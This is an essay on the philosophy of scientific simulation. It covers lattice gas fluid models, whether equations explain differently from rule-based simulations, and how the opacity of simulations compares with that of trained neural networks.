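No regular three-dimensional grid has enough symmetry to yield the equations of fluid flow, so physicists used a four-dimensional grid with 24 directions and projected it onto three dimensions. But 24 directions allow about 16 million arrangements of particles at each site. In *Lattice Fluid Dynamics*, Succi (2023) says the resulting amount of computation needed for collisions was the main reason interest in the method faded in the early 1990s.

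Random noise was another problem. With d = 0.2, the average velocity of 1,000 sites still fluctuates by about 0.018 links per step, which is nearly a tenth of the flow speed in the water example. The lattice Boltzmann method, which replaced lattice gases, removes most of the noise by storing the averages N at each site instead of individual particles. Engineers now use it for flows around cars and aircraft.

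### Conservation laws that nobody wanted

The rules can also conserve too many quantities. If all collisions were head-on, the number of particles travelling east minus the number travelling west would never change, because collisions would add or remove them in pairs. The same would be true of the other two lines. With the total number of particles, that makes four conserved quantities, but a two-dimensional fluid should have only three, its mass and the two components of its momentum. The fourth would affect the large-scale flow in a way that no real fluid shows. The gas therefore needs three-way collisions. The one in the table changes the difference between east and west from 1 to −1 while keeping the momentum at zero.

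Three years after the gas appeared, Gianluigi Zanetti found conserved quantities that its inventors had missed. One of them involves the northward momentum in alternate east–west rows of sites, numbered odd and even. Particles travelling east or west have no northward momentum, and all the others move to a neighbouring row at every step. All the northward momentum in the even rows is therefore in the odd rows one step later, and back in the even rows after two. Collisions can't change it, since they conserve momentum at each site. The gas therefore conserves the northward momentum that starts in the even rows separately from that which starts in the odd rows. The same is true of momentum perpendicular to the rows along the grid's other two directions.

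Wolf-Gladrow reports that these conserved quantities affect all versions of the hexagonal gas but usually do little harm, because ordinary starting arrangements and obstacles don't raise them above the noise. More worryingly, no general method exists for finding all the conserved quantities of a lattice gas. Even in a model with two kinds of collision and a published derivation, people had overlooked a consequence of the rules that takes only a few lines to prove.

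### What philosophers have made of the lattice gas

In *New Mathematics for Old Physics*, Anouk Barberousse and Cyrille Imbert argue that lattice fluids keep to the basic laws of statistical physics and are no less theoretical than traditional models. They accept that these models seem at first sight to misrepresent real fluids blatantly. Their paper replies to Fritz Rohrlich, Evelyn Fox Keller and R. I. G. Hughes, and it rejects the view, held by some writers, that cellular-automaton models are phenomenological, which roughly means that they imitate the appearance of a phenomenon without a theory behind them.

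The derivation supports the conclusion that automaton models of this kind need not be phenomenological. It uses the same conservation laws and the same method of approximation as the theory of real gases, and no one has to adjust the rules until the pictures look right. The conclusion is suitably limited, since a forest-fire automaton with rules chosen to produce realistic-looking fires could still be phenomenological.

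Robert Batterman and Collin Rice drew a more ambitious conclusion in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They argue that a model explains a system's behavior when we can show that the details on which the two differ are irrelevant. They object to the common view that a model explains something by sharing the relevant features with it, because a list of shared features doesn't tell us why those features matter and the rest don't. Physicists can show that many systems with different small-scale details behave alike on a large scale, and they say such systems belong to the same universality class. For Batterman and Rice, the lattice gas helps explain the flow of water because both are in the same class.

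Lange, whose account of dimensional explanation also depends on leaving out irrelevant details, replied to Batterman and Rice in 2015. One of his objections is that they still rely on shared features, because whatever puts water and the lattice gas in the same class is something the two have in common. Also, if belonging to the same class were enough for an explanation, a bucket of water would explain the lattice gas just as well as the lattice gas explains the water.

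Lange seems to be right about shared features. Conservation of momentum enters the derivation at one step and the symmetry of the grid at another, and removing either changes the resulting equation. But Batterman and Rice are right that people couldn't have found the relevant features just by comparing the gas with water. The square-grid gas also has local collisions that conserve particle number and momentum, and it takes the derivation to show that these aren't enough to produce the equation.

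The lattice gas explains only what follows from the form of the equation. It can explain why water and olive oil produce the same pattern of flow at the same Reynolds number, but not why olive oil is so much more viscous, which requires studying the actual molecules.

### Which rules allow a derivation

D'Humières and Lallemand (1986), in *Lattice gas automata for fluid mechanics*, name two conditions for obtaining the Navier–Stokes equation: the grid must have enough symmetry, and the collisions must obey the usual conservation laws. The derivation also relies on several other properties of the rules:

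- Particles move only to neighbouring sites, so a conserved quantity can't leave a region without crossing its boundary.
- Collisions quickly erase everything about the starting arrangement except the conserved quantities. A large-scale equation then has only those to keep track of.
- Large-scale changes are much slower than this. For a disturbance 100 links wide, Wolf-Gladrow estimates a few steps for the collisions to do their work, about 100 for sound to cross it and about 10,000 for viscosity to smooth it out.
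- Particles that meet are close to independent.
- The rules conserve nothing else that affects the flow.

These conditions are less demanding in one way than those of Israeli and Goldenfeld. The fluid equation only has to be approximately right on average, while their coarse-grained rules had to give exactly the right result from every starting row.

Most agent-based models have no such derivation. In Schelling's model, the number of people in each group stays the same, but a person can jump to any suitable empty square, leaving one neighbourhood and appearing in another without passing through the area between them. The equation for a flow across a boundary therefore doesn't apply. The simulated households of Long House Valley eat their maize, split, die out and leave. There are only hundreds of them, so their averages aren't smooth, and the land varies from one hectare to the next, so the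 averages also depend on the place. The person-by-person epidemic comes closer. Nobody enters or leaves the population, and if people move about enough, those who meet are nearly independent, which is why the estimate of β from the infection radius works.

Finding rules that produce a given equation is no easier than deriving an equation from rules. *Discrete Fluids* calls this the problem of an "inverse compiler" and says that solving it in general is likely to be impractical, if not impossible. Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau could design their rules because physicists already knew which conservation laws a fluid obeys. Social scientists rarely know of comparable laws for a city or a market.

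A derivation also shows programmers which of their choices matter. In the lattice gas, a programmer who adds a kind of collision that conserves particle number and momentum can expect the viscosity to change but the fluid equation to stay the same. In the tag model of cooperation, by contrast, nobody knew how much the results depended on how the program settled ties until Edmonds and Hales rebuilt it. Modellers without a derivation can still fit an equation to their simulation's output, but even one that fits well may not hold if the rules change.

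## Whether the two forms of explanation differ in kind

Physicists can describe the lattice gas with either collision rules or a fluid equation. Someone who has the equation can say why water and olive oil flow alike at the same Reynolds number. Someone who has only run the rules can report that the simulated flow looked right. This suggests that equations explain things in a way that rules cannot. The argument for such a difference in kind has three premises:

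1. An equation lets its user draw conclusions about a process without carrying the process out.
2. A set of rules yields conclusions only when somebody runs it.
3. To explain something, a person must be able to draw conclusions about it without carrying the process out.

If the claims about equations, rules and explaining are all true, equations explain phenomena, while rule-based simulations only reproduce them. The first two claims are close to Wolfram's contrast between traditional theories and programs. The third resembles de Regt and Dieks's test for an intelligible theory.

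### One step of an epidemic

Modellers usually calculate the SIR equations in steps. They choose a step length Δt and treat the rates as constant during each step. The equation for infected people then becomes

I(t + Δt) = I(t) + (βS(t)I(t)/N − γI(t))Δt

and the equations for S and R change in the same way. In the measles town, with 990 people susceptible and 10 infected, a step of a tenth of a day adds 1.60 infections and subtracts 0.125 recoveries. That leaves 988.4 people susceptible and 11.47 infected. The computer puts these numbers back into the formulas and repeats.

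Solving the SIR equations step by step turns them into an update rule. Running that rule is a rule-based simulation whose parts are three groups, whereas Breitwieser and colleagues' version had 2,010 people. People who use the equations this way to find next week's cases are therefore carrying out a process, which is a problem for the claim that equations don't require one.

The same formula is a problem for the claim about rules, because anyone can see from it, without running the simulation, that the number of infected people falls whenever βS/N is less than γ, whatever the step length. For measles, this happens when fewer than about 78 of the 1,000 people are still susceptible.

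Modellers also derive equations from rules, as Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich show for the replicator equation. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population use a strategy with an average fitness of 3, while the average for the whole population is 2. In the next generation, 40 × 3/2, or 60 per cent, will use it. This calculation is a rule for getting from one generation to the next. If evolution is continuous, the rule becomes a differential equation. Mathematicians can often work out from the equation which mixtures of strategies stay constant and which are stable, but they have to calculate the path and speed of the change numerically.

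### Cellular automata as mathematics

A cellular automaton is also a piece of mathematics, though a defender of the argument could say that the SIR update rule gets its advantages from an equation and that a cellular automaton has no equation behind it. Vichniac (1984) points out in *Simulating Physics with Cellular Automata* that the automaton's rule is a function that takes the present states of the neighbouring cells and gives a cell's next state. Applying this rule everywhere at once gives a function F that turns one whole grid into the next. The grid after three steps is F(F(F(x))), where x is the starting grid.

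F is even continuous, although each cell jumps between separate states, if two grids count as close when they agree over a large area around a fixed cell. When each cell's next state depends only on its immediate neighbourhood, two grids that agree up to 50 cells away from the fixed cell will still agree up to 49 cells away after one step, so close grids have close successors.

However, this doesn't help much with prediction. Every program that takes an input and produces an output computes some function, and calling it a function doesn't help people find the output any sooner. The function for rule 110 is very short, but nobody has a general shortcut to its millionth row. Faster prediction requires a shortcut, which some rules have. The number of students in hats is easy to find for any row, and physicists derived an equation for the lattice gas from its collisions.

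Equations can lack shortcuts as thoroughly as rules can. Omohundro (1984), in *Modelling Cellular Automata with Partial Differential Equations*, constructed ten differential equations that reproduce any cellular automaton on a square grid in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. A smooth bump over each grid point represents a cell, and the bump's height, always close to a whole number, gives the cell's state. In each cycle, the equations copy the latest grid into nine of the ten variables, shift eight of the copies by one cell, each in a different direction, and combine all nine to produce the next grid in the tenth variable.

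With the right settings, these equations behave like the Game of Life and are just as hard to predict. Omohundro mentions a starting state that eventually becomes flat if Fermat's last theorem is true and leaves a single bump if it is false. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the state would become flat, but no one discovered this by inspecting the equations. Omohundro admits that the equations are somewhat artificial, and their variables don't measure anything, so they have none of the benefits of units. Still, they are differential equations, and they are a counterexample to the idea that this form by itself lets people predict the result without following the process step by step.

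### Rules without an equation behind them

In *Cellular Automata as an Alternative to (Rather than an Approximation of) Differential Equations*, Toffoli (1984) asks why scientists should start from an equation if a computer is going to do the work in steps anyway. Few differential equations have an analytic solution, and Toffoli argues that calculating the rest on a computer is "at least three levels removed" from the physical world. Physicists first simplify the world into a differential equation. They then replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and separate time steps, which introduces an error. Finally, they round every number to fit the computer's memory.

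A cellular automaton is defined from the start on a grid with a few states per cell, so a computer can run it exactly. Toffoli writes that the results have the force of theorems about the model.

Toffoli's example is the heat equation, which assigns a temperature to every point in space. But a thermometer can only measure the average temperature over a small volume, and its readings fluctuate wildly if that volume is too small. So the equation's smoothness can't be why it works. Toffoli thinks it works because it captures other features of heat, such as that heat spreads only to neighbouring places and that the total amount stays the same. Rules can also capture these features.

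In Toffoli's alternative, the share of cells in state 1 in a region replaces a smooth quantity like temperature. In a region of one cell, this share can only be 0 or 1, whereas in a region of 100 cells it can be any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1. A larger region gives a finer value but a less precise location. The share also changes gradually from place to place, because large regions around neighbouring cells have most of their cells in common.

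The lattice gas, which physicists published two years later, supports Toffoli's view of why such equations work, but it doesn't show that people can do without equations. To compare an automaton with a thermometer reading, Toffoli has to define a quantity, which he describes as changing much as if a differential equation drove it. Someone who knew that equation could probably predict more about the automaton's large-scale behaviour than someone who knew only the rule. And if the rule is wrong, even an exact run will give wrong results about heat.

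### Understanding through control

The physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known version of the idea that understanding requires a shortcut. Following Paul Dirac, he held that people understand an equation if they can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. In *Surprised by a Nanowire*, Lenhard (2005) argues that simulation has introduced another sort of understanding, the ability to control what happens.

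Lenhard's main example is a simulation, published in 1990 by Uzi Landman and colleagues, of the motion of individual atoms as a nickel tip approached a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped to the tip, and when the tip moved away it drew out a wire about a nanometre thick. The simulation was based on well-known laws, but the result amazed Landman because gold "is not supposed to do this". Some years later, researchers confirmed the effect with an atomic force microscope.

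Landman also simulated a lubricant in a very narrow gap between two sliding surfaces. The lubricant's long molecules formed layers and behaved like a soft solid, which increased friction. When Landman's team made the width of the gap oscillate, the layers broke up and friction fell.

Lenhard argues that researchers who vary a model get a feel for it that lets them predict what the system will do and intervene in it, as engineers must be able to do to build something. Lenhard considers this a practical kind of understanding and compares it with medical research on animals, where much about the animal's body also remains unknown.

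A natural objection is that people often control things they don't understand. Brewers managed fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Lenhard expects this kind of objection, accepts that explanations based on theory are superior, and suggests that they may be unavailable in much of nanoscience. This response barely challenges the premise about explanation, because Lenhard claims that the nanowire simulation gives people control but grants that it doesn't explain the wire in the usual sense.

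Lenhard may even concede too much in the case of the lubricant. Landman's pictures show neat layers while friction is high, and disordered molecules moving in and out of the gap after friction has fallen. Someone who has seen the pictures has an idea of why the oscillation works, and might guess that anything else that disturbs the layers would also reduce friction. That guess needs testing, but it can be made about a new case without running a simulation. The gold wire is a better example of control without explanation, because watching the wire form doesn't reveal why gold behaves so strangely.

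### Four theories of explanation

Whether explaining requires a shortcut depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers have proposed several theories, which can be compared using an outbreak of seasonal influenza that Breitwieser and colleagues modelled with both equations and simulated people. When everyone is susceptible, one case leads to 1.3 others on average. According to the equations, if almost everyone is susceptible at first, the outbreak ends after about 42 per cent of people have caught the disease. The fact to be explained is that it ends while more than half the population could still catch it.

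The equations explain this with a threshold: the number of infected people falls once fewer than 77 per cent of the population are susceptible. In the simulation, infected people start to recover before they have encountered enough susceptible people to replace themselves.

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Where the laws involve chance, they need only make the event very likely. The end of the outbreak follows from the SIR equations and the starting numbers. If Epstein is right that every run of a simulation is a deduction, it also follows from the simulation's rules, starting state and random numbers. Hempel did not require anyone to be able to follow the derivation, and he regarded understanding as too subjective to matter to explanation.

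The trouble with both models is that they contain no obvious laws. It isn't a law of nature that people mix evenly, or that they wander at random through a box. At best, each model is what Hempel called a potential explanation, which has the form of an explanation but may not be true.

In Philip Kitcher's unification theory, scientists explain by deriving as many facts as they can from as few patterns of argument as they can, and the patterns must be strict. The SIR equations do well by this standard. The same few lines of algebra, with different values of β and γ, cover influenza, measles and a town where half the people are already immune. The simulation's three rules also cover both diseases, but each result needs its own derivation of perhaps millions of steps. If these derivations share only the fact that someone chose some rules and ran them, the pattern is so loose that almost any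 result would fit it. Kitcher's theory therefore favours the equations, but the difference is one of degree, since a set of rules can also be strict and cover many cases.

James Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if somebody intervened on its causes. Modellers can answer this type of question with either equations or a simulation. They can calculate from the equations that cutting the transmission rate by a quarter would bring the reproduction number from 1.3 to just under 1 and prevent the outbreak. They can also discover this by running the simulation again at the lower rate, though this takes longer than the algebra. The simulation also lets them find out what would happen if people moved only half as far at each step, which they can't work out from the equations because those contain no distances.

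Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism: the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. The simulation meets this standard better than the equations because it contains people who come near one another, pass on the disease and recover, while the equations contain only three totals. A supporter of this theory might accept the equations as a summary of what the mechanism does. But the parts must also resemble the real ones, and the simulated people's random wandering is a poor imitation of daily life. The smallpox simulation of Portland, with its workplaces, schools and timetables, would come closer.

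None of these theories puts equations and rules into separate classes because of their form. Kitcher and the mechanists disagree about which epidemic model explains better, but Hempel's and Woodward's criteria apply to both models in the same way. None of the theories has a general requirement that people be able to reach the conclusion without carrying out the process. That requirement is more plausible for human understanding, which simulations often make difficult. But it separates models that have shortcuts from models that don't, and HadCM3, though largely made of equations, lacks a shortcut, as does a large run of the Game of Life.

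### What economists accept

Many economists nevertheless act as if only derived results could explain anything. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, searched five of the most prestigious economics journals for articles with "simulation" in the title. They found 47 in one database and 112 in another, and a substantial share of these were about statistical methods. They saw no sign of growing interest, and many of the articles dated from the 1960s, when simulation was new.

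Economists do use computers, for example to work out how prices and output in a large model of a whole economy would respond to a new tax. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski call this computation, because the computer only derives the consequences of an existing theory. In what they call true simulation, artificial agents follow their own rules and the modeller watches what emerges. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski think economists prefer computation because economists want to derive each result from a few basic assumptions about rational choice and equilibrium. They compare this ideal with Kitcher's theory of explanation.

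A simulated stock market by Blake LeBaron and colleagues suggests that a preference for derivation can lead to less realistic assumptions. They derived an equilibrium for the market by assuming that all traders had the same attitude to risk, and used it as a benchmark. In the simulation, each trader had its own collection of forecasting rules and periodically discarded the worst. Real traders also use different strategies and change them according to past success, so the assumption that made the derivation possible was the less realistic one.

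Opacity can't be the whole reason for the economists' preference, since nobody can follow every step of a large equilibrium calculation either. Economists seem to care at least as much about whether a model starts from the accepted theory. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski recognise that counting titles is a crude way to measure the preference, and Velupillai and Zambelli, in *The Epistemology of Simulation, Computation and Dynamics in Economics*, disagree that economists avoid simulation. Physicists, whom economists have often taken as an example, adopted simulation readily. The preference is therefore better evidence of what economists reward than of what an explanation requires.

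### Whether simulation raises new problems

Even if simulations don't explain in a new way, they could still raise new problems for philosophers. Frigg and Reiss consider four reasons for thinking so and conclude that simulations raise few new problems, if any. Biologists study mice to learn about people, so simulations are not the only method that uses a stand-in, even if they create artificial worlds, as some writers say. Others place simulation between theory and experiment, but Frigg and Reiss think thought experiments and ordinary mathematical models belong there just as much. They add that scientists had to justify complicated models full of approximations before they had computers.

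The remaining claim is that simulations relate to the world in a new way. Frigg and Reiss answer it with a pendulum whose arm has a hinge. Physicists can solve the equation analytically when the hinge is locked, but they need a computer when it is released. The symbols for the angle of the hinge and the position of the weight stand for the same things in both cases.

According to Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, Humphreys replies that existing philosophy has no adequate account of processes that people cannot follow, or of how scientists apply the results to the world. He also thinks philosophers should take into account what a computer can calculate in the time available. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich see merit in both positions and trace much of the disagreement to definitions. Frigg and Reiss treat a simulation as a type of model, while Humphreys treats it as a program on an actual machine.

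According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also define computer simulation differently. Some define it as a way of solving or approximating a model's equations, and others as any system run on a computer and meant to mimic another system. Schelling's grid mimics a city but approximates no equations, so it is a simulation only under the broader definition. Frigg and Reiss mostly discuss equations that nobody can solve analytically, which limits what their argument can show about rules.

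Frigg and Reiss concede that results a computer has calculated in steps are often less revealing than an analytic solution, because people can't read general features off them. They also concede that failures are harder to diagnose. If a model with an analytic solution doesn't fit the data and the algebra is correct, one of its assumptions must be wrong, but if a computer has solved the model in steps, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the calculation. Even a good fit could result from two errors that cancel out. This is a version of the Duhem problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. When scientists can test several assumptions only in combination, they can't tell which one is to blame for a failure. Frigg and Reiss agree with Winsberg that the problem is new to scientific modelling.

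These concessions support part of Humphreys's position, but they don't separate equations from rules. Diagnosis is hardest where a program approximates an equation, as in HadCM3. A cellular automaton's program doesn't approximate an equation, so a correct run has no approximation error, although programming mistakes and unreported choices can still mislead people. A modeller who sees a row of six live cells die out in the Game of Life has learned how the Game of Life behaves, whereas one who sees a pendulum swing wider and wider in a step-by-step simulation may have learned only that the steps were too long.

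## How the opacity of simulations compares with that of neural networks

People cannot follow every step of a large simulation or a trained neural network. But when a result is strange, they often have a much better chance of finding the cause in a simulation than in a neural network. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, illustrates a similar difference with two chess programs.

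The version of Stockfish that Grünke describes judged a chess position with a formula that people had written. It added up features such as the remaining pieces, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns, each multiplied by a weight, and gave the result in pawns. It examined up to 60 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and a neural network with random connection strengths. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, while training adjusted the network's millions of connection strengths. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

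Nobody could work through all of Stockfish's or AlphaZero's calculations for a whole game. But if Stockfish made an odd move, its programmers could look up which positions it had compared and how much each feature had counted. When Deep Blue, an earlier IBM program of the same type, made an unexpected move against Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers traced and fixed a bug in this way. Grünke argues that nobody could repair AlphaZero like this, because nobody knows what changing a single connection strength would do. Engineers could retrain it or block the move, but they would not know what had caused it. Stockfish's developers have since replaced its hand-written formula with a neural network, because the network plays better.

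### Rules, names, steps and interactions

Particle physicists use simulations and neural networks side by side, and Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, compare the two. One of their examples is a network that Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained in 2014 to tell the traces of a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary collisions. It had five hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output, with 300 units in each. Here it is next to Breitwieser and colleagues' person-by-person measles simulation:

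| | Measles simulation | Collision-sorting network |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rules | Modellers wrote three rules, and a search fitted some of the values in them | Physicists chose the layout and the training method, and training set the connection strengths |
| What the parts stand for | People, their positions and their state of health | Measurements at the input, a type of collision at the output, nothing specified in between |
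| Steps for one result | About 2 million applications of the rules | About 360,000 multiplications between the hidden layers |
| Main obstacle | How people affect one another over 1,000 steps | What the units contribute, singly and together |

The number of steps does not explain why networks seem harder to understand. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could check the network's answer for one collision in about six weeks, compared with almost eight months for the measles run. Training takes far longer, because Baldi and colleagues used 2.6 million examples, and a single pass through them takes more than 900 billion multiplications, not counting the work of correcting the connection strengths.

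Whether people can read a simulation's rules also seems to depend less on who wrote them than on whether the parts have names people understand. A computer search found rules for how the simulated Anasazi chose their fields, and people could read them because the search used building blocks that people had supplied.

Physicists usually help a neural network by calculating meaningful quantities for it, such as the mass of a particle reconstructed from its decay products. In an experiment by Baldi and colleagues, deep networks given only more basic measurements outperformed networks with one hidden layer that were given both the measurements and the calculated quantities. Boge and Grünke conclude that this improvement meant losing some insight into how the physical variables are related.

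In particle physics, a full simulation of the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider can involve about a million lines of code, and some parts are just functions fitted to measurements. But physicists wrote each part for a purpose, documented it and can test it alone and together with the others. Boge and Grünke think a well-organised team can make such a simulation fairly transparent. They expect progress with neural networks too, but by different methods, because much of the opacity of networks comes from how people produce them.

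### Algorithm, code and run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency, because people may know one thing about a program and not another. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data.

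The tag model of cooperation had a published algorithm, but the rule for settling ties was only in the code. Creel gives a similar example from cosmology, where scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found unknown coding errors by doing the same calculation with two standard software packages. CovidSim lacked run transparency when researchers could reproduce its results on one computer system but not on another. Cosmic rays can also corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and no one could discover this by reading the program.

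The reverse is often true of a trained network. The code that multiplies and adds is short and well understood, and an engineer can record the value of every unit as an image passes through. Creel argues that people still lack functional transparency, because they don't know the procedure by which the learned connection strengths lead to the right classification. Climate models can have a similar problem, since they contain many local repairs with no basis in theory, which can make it unclear what algorithm the model as a whole follows.

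Conway's Game of Life does not fit easily into this scheme, because a small run can be transparent in all three ways and still be opaque by Beisbart's definition. Creel accepts that people may be unable to predict the outcome of some computations without completing them.

### How a network learns and what it learns

Boge and Grünke separate the question of how a network learns from the question of what it has learned. The first question has a lot in common with the problem of simulations. Training starts from a state, usually random connection strengths, and repeatedly applies a stated update rule to them. It therefore has the form of a rule-based simulation, even if the changing connection strengths don't represent anything outside the network.

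In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use this similarity to explain why researchers who can observe every moment of training still fail to understand it. They treat the connection strengths as the state of a complex system and the training data as its environment. They attribute the opacity to feedback during training and to training's sensitivity to both the starting values and the data.

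Two connection strengths are enough to show the effect of the starting values. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and that the output should equal the input. The product w₁w₂ must then reach 1. If the input is always 1, the usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes these small changes:

change in w₁ = η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

change in w₂ = η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Both strengths end up close to 1 if they start at 0.10 and −0.09, but close to −1 if they start at 0.09 and −0.10. The process also involves feedback, because the change in each strength depends on the current value of the other.

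Adding the two formulas shows that the sum of the strengths grows in whichever direction it starts, positive or negative, and subtracting one formula from the other shows that their difference shrinks. The two trained networks also give the same outputs, because −1 times −1 is 1. Stein and Raidl suggest that some learning opacity may be impossible to remove, since networks could not learn in the same way without the features that cause it. That may be true of the individual connection strengths in a large network, but in this small one people can predict the trained network's outputs whether the strengths become positive or negative.

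Understanding what a network has learned is a different problem, which Humphreys called representational opacity. According to Ratti (2026) in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys pointed out that a computer, not a person, constructs the details of a deep network's internal representations. These representations are implicit, so people have to work out what they refer to, and they are distributed over many units.

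A made-up example shows why this is awkward. Let i be 1 if a person is infected and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if the person is staying at home and 0 if not. The measles simulation would store the two facts separately. A network might store i + s in one unit and i − s in another. A value of 1 in the first unit could then mean an infected person who is not at home or an uninfected person who is. Anyone who knows the arrangement can still recover both facts. For example, i is half the sum of the two units' values. But a real network may use hundreds of units, and nobody has written down the arrangement.

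Boge and Grünke suspect that part of this problem is different in kind from anything in simulations. They imagine Laplace's demon, a being with practically unlimited powers of calculation, working through every step of a simulation, of a network's training and of the finished network. The demon might still not know what physical mechanism produced the patterns the network picks up, because no procedure leads from the network's output to the right theory. They call this model-opacity and speculate that no being could overcome it with certainty.

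However, no procedure leads from ordinary experimental data to the right theory either, and physicists still find theories by guessing and testing. Boge and Grünke themselves hold that every kind of opacity they describe continues one already found in science without computers. Model-opacity seems to describe well how far a successful prediction can be from an explanation, but it seems a weaker reason to think that people will never find the explanation.

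Humphreys worried that computers were pushing people out of the centre of science. Ratti replies with the idea of epistemic control, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a method's behaviour to respond to the standards of the field. A network that recognises cancer from irrelevant marks on the images fails this condition. The tracing condition requires that scientists can explain, in the field's terms, how the result came about. A psychiatrist can do this for a model that uses the thickness of the cortex, but hardly for one that constructs its own measures from brain scans. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, since scientists still control other important parts of a machine-learning system and control is a matter of degree.

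### Why short rule lists are easy to understand

Machine-learning researchers who want people to understand their models often recommend short lists of rules. This seems to conflict with the measles simulation and the Game of Life, which are opaque even though their lists of rules are very short. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the example of a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest.

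Creel quotes a test from another computer scientist, Zachary Lipton, by which a model is transparent if a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this with Rudin's list in seconds. They can also use it to answer what-if questions, and see, for example, that a 22-year-old with two earlier offences would get a different prediction at 24. Lipton didn't think rules were inherently transparent, and warned that a very long list could be harder to follow than a small neural network.

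The main difference is that Rudin's list is applied once to each person, and the result doesn't affect the next prediction. In a simulation, the result of one rule becomes part of the conditions for the next, both for the same individual and for others nearby. The list could have this problem too if the police watched the people it flagged. They might arrest more of them, which would raise their number of recorded offences and make the list flag them again. The rules would be as short as before, but working out how many residents the list would flag in ten years would probably require a simulation.

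Repetition and interaction only make opacity possible, since the row of students in hats has both and people can still calculate the number of hats directly. Networks can also have this sort of opacity without any training. Let a, b and c be the colours of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, with 1 for black. The following network has three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, b + c)

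h₂ = max(0, b + c − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a + b + c − 2)

y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃

The output y is the cell's next colour under rule 110. For three black cells it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and for a white cell followed by two black ones it is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. Both match the rule's table. Every part has a clear meaning. For example, h₃ is 1 only if all three cells are black.

If an engineer puts a copy of this network at every cell and stacks 1,000 such rows, the resulting very deep network calculates the thousandth row of rule 110. The engineer wrote every connection strength and knows what it is for, but has no general shortcut to the output. The collision-sorting network has only five hidden layers, so nobody needs a shortcut, but people don't know what its units mean. Large language models can have both problems. They have billions of learned connection strengths, and they write by running the network once for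 each word or part of a word and feeding the result back in.

### Wolfram's trainable rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram went further in combining the two by making cellular automata trainable. In what he calls rule arrays, the rule can differ between cells and between steps. Training consists of switching the rule at one randomly chosen place and keeping the change unless it makes the result worse.

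One experiment started with a single black cell and two rules, 4 and 146. The aim was a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Under rule 4, a black cell with white neighbours stays black and no other cell turns black, so the single cell survives forever. Under rule 146, such a cell turns white. A person can therefore solve the problem easily by using rule 146 at the cell's position in the step where the pattern should end, and rule 4 everywhere else.

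Wolfram's random search usually found something much messier, with complicated patterns that happened to die out at the right moment. Different searches also gave very different arrays. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated behaviour that turns out to be useful, without building any recognisable mechanism. On this view, computational irreducibility is why people shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

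The experiments show that training can succeed without producing an understandable mechanism, even when a simple one exists, but not that this always happens. The random search rewarded arrays only for lasting the right number of steps, so nothing favoured a tidy solution over a messy one. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change, the search found a slow but "mechanical" solution to a similar problem. How messy the result is therefore depends partly on the training method. It also depends on the task, because a pattern that has to last 50 steps gives a search no regularities to discover, whereas epidemics and photographs contain many.

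Inferring irreducibility from complicated pictures is also risky. Rule 146 looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact, very simple description of its large black areas. Wolfram allows for such cases, which he calls pockets of reducibility, and says that a science of machine learning would have to find ones that people care about. Even a proof that nobody could get a network's answer faster than by running it wouldn't show whether its units have a meaning.

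### The link between a model and the world

Scientists mostly want to use a model to understand a phenomenon, rather than to understand the model itself. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity limits this use much less than people think, and that the main limit is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, social scientists who use Schelling's model to understand segregation need evidence that real people move for the reasons the model assumes, but they can ignore which programming language the modeller used and how one particular simulated resident moved.

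Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only on signs of disease.
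- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it was right 91 per cent of the time. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures.

According to Sullivan, people can understand something about skin cancer from the first network, much less about disease from the second, and nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the third. Since the networks are equally opaque, the difference in understanding must come from the link between each network and the phenomenon it models.

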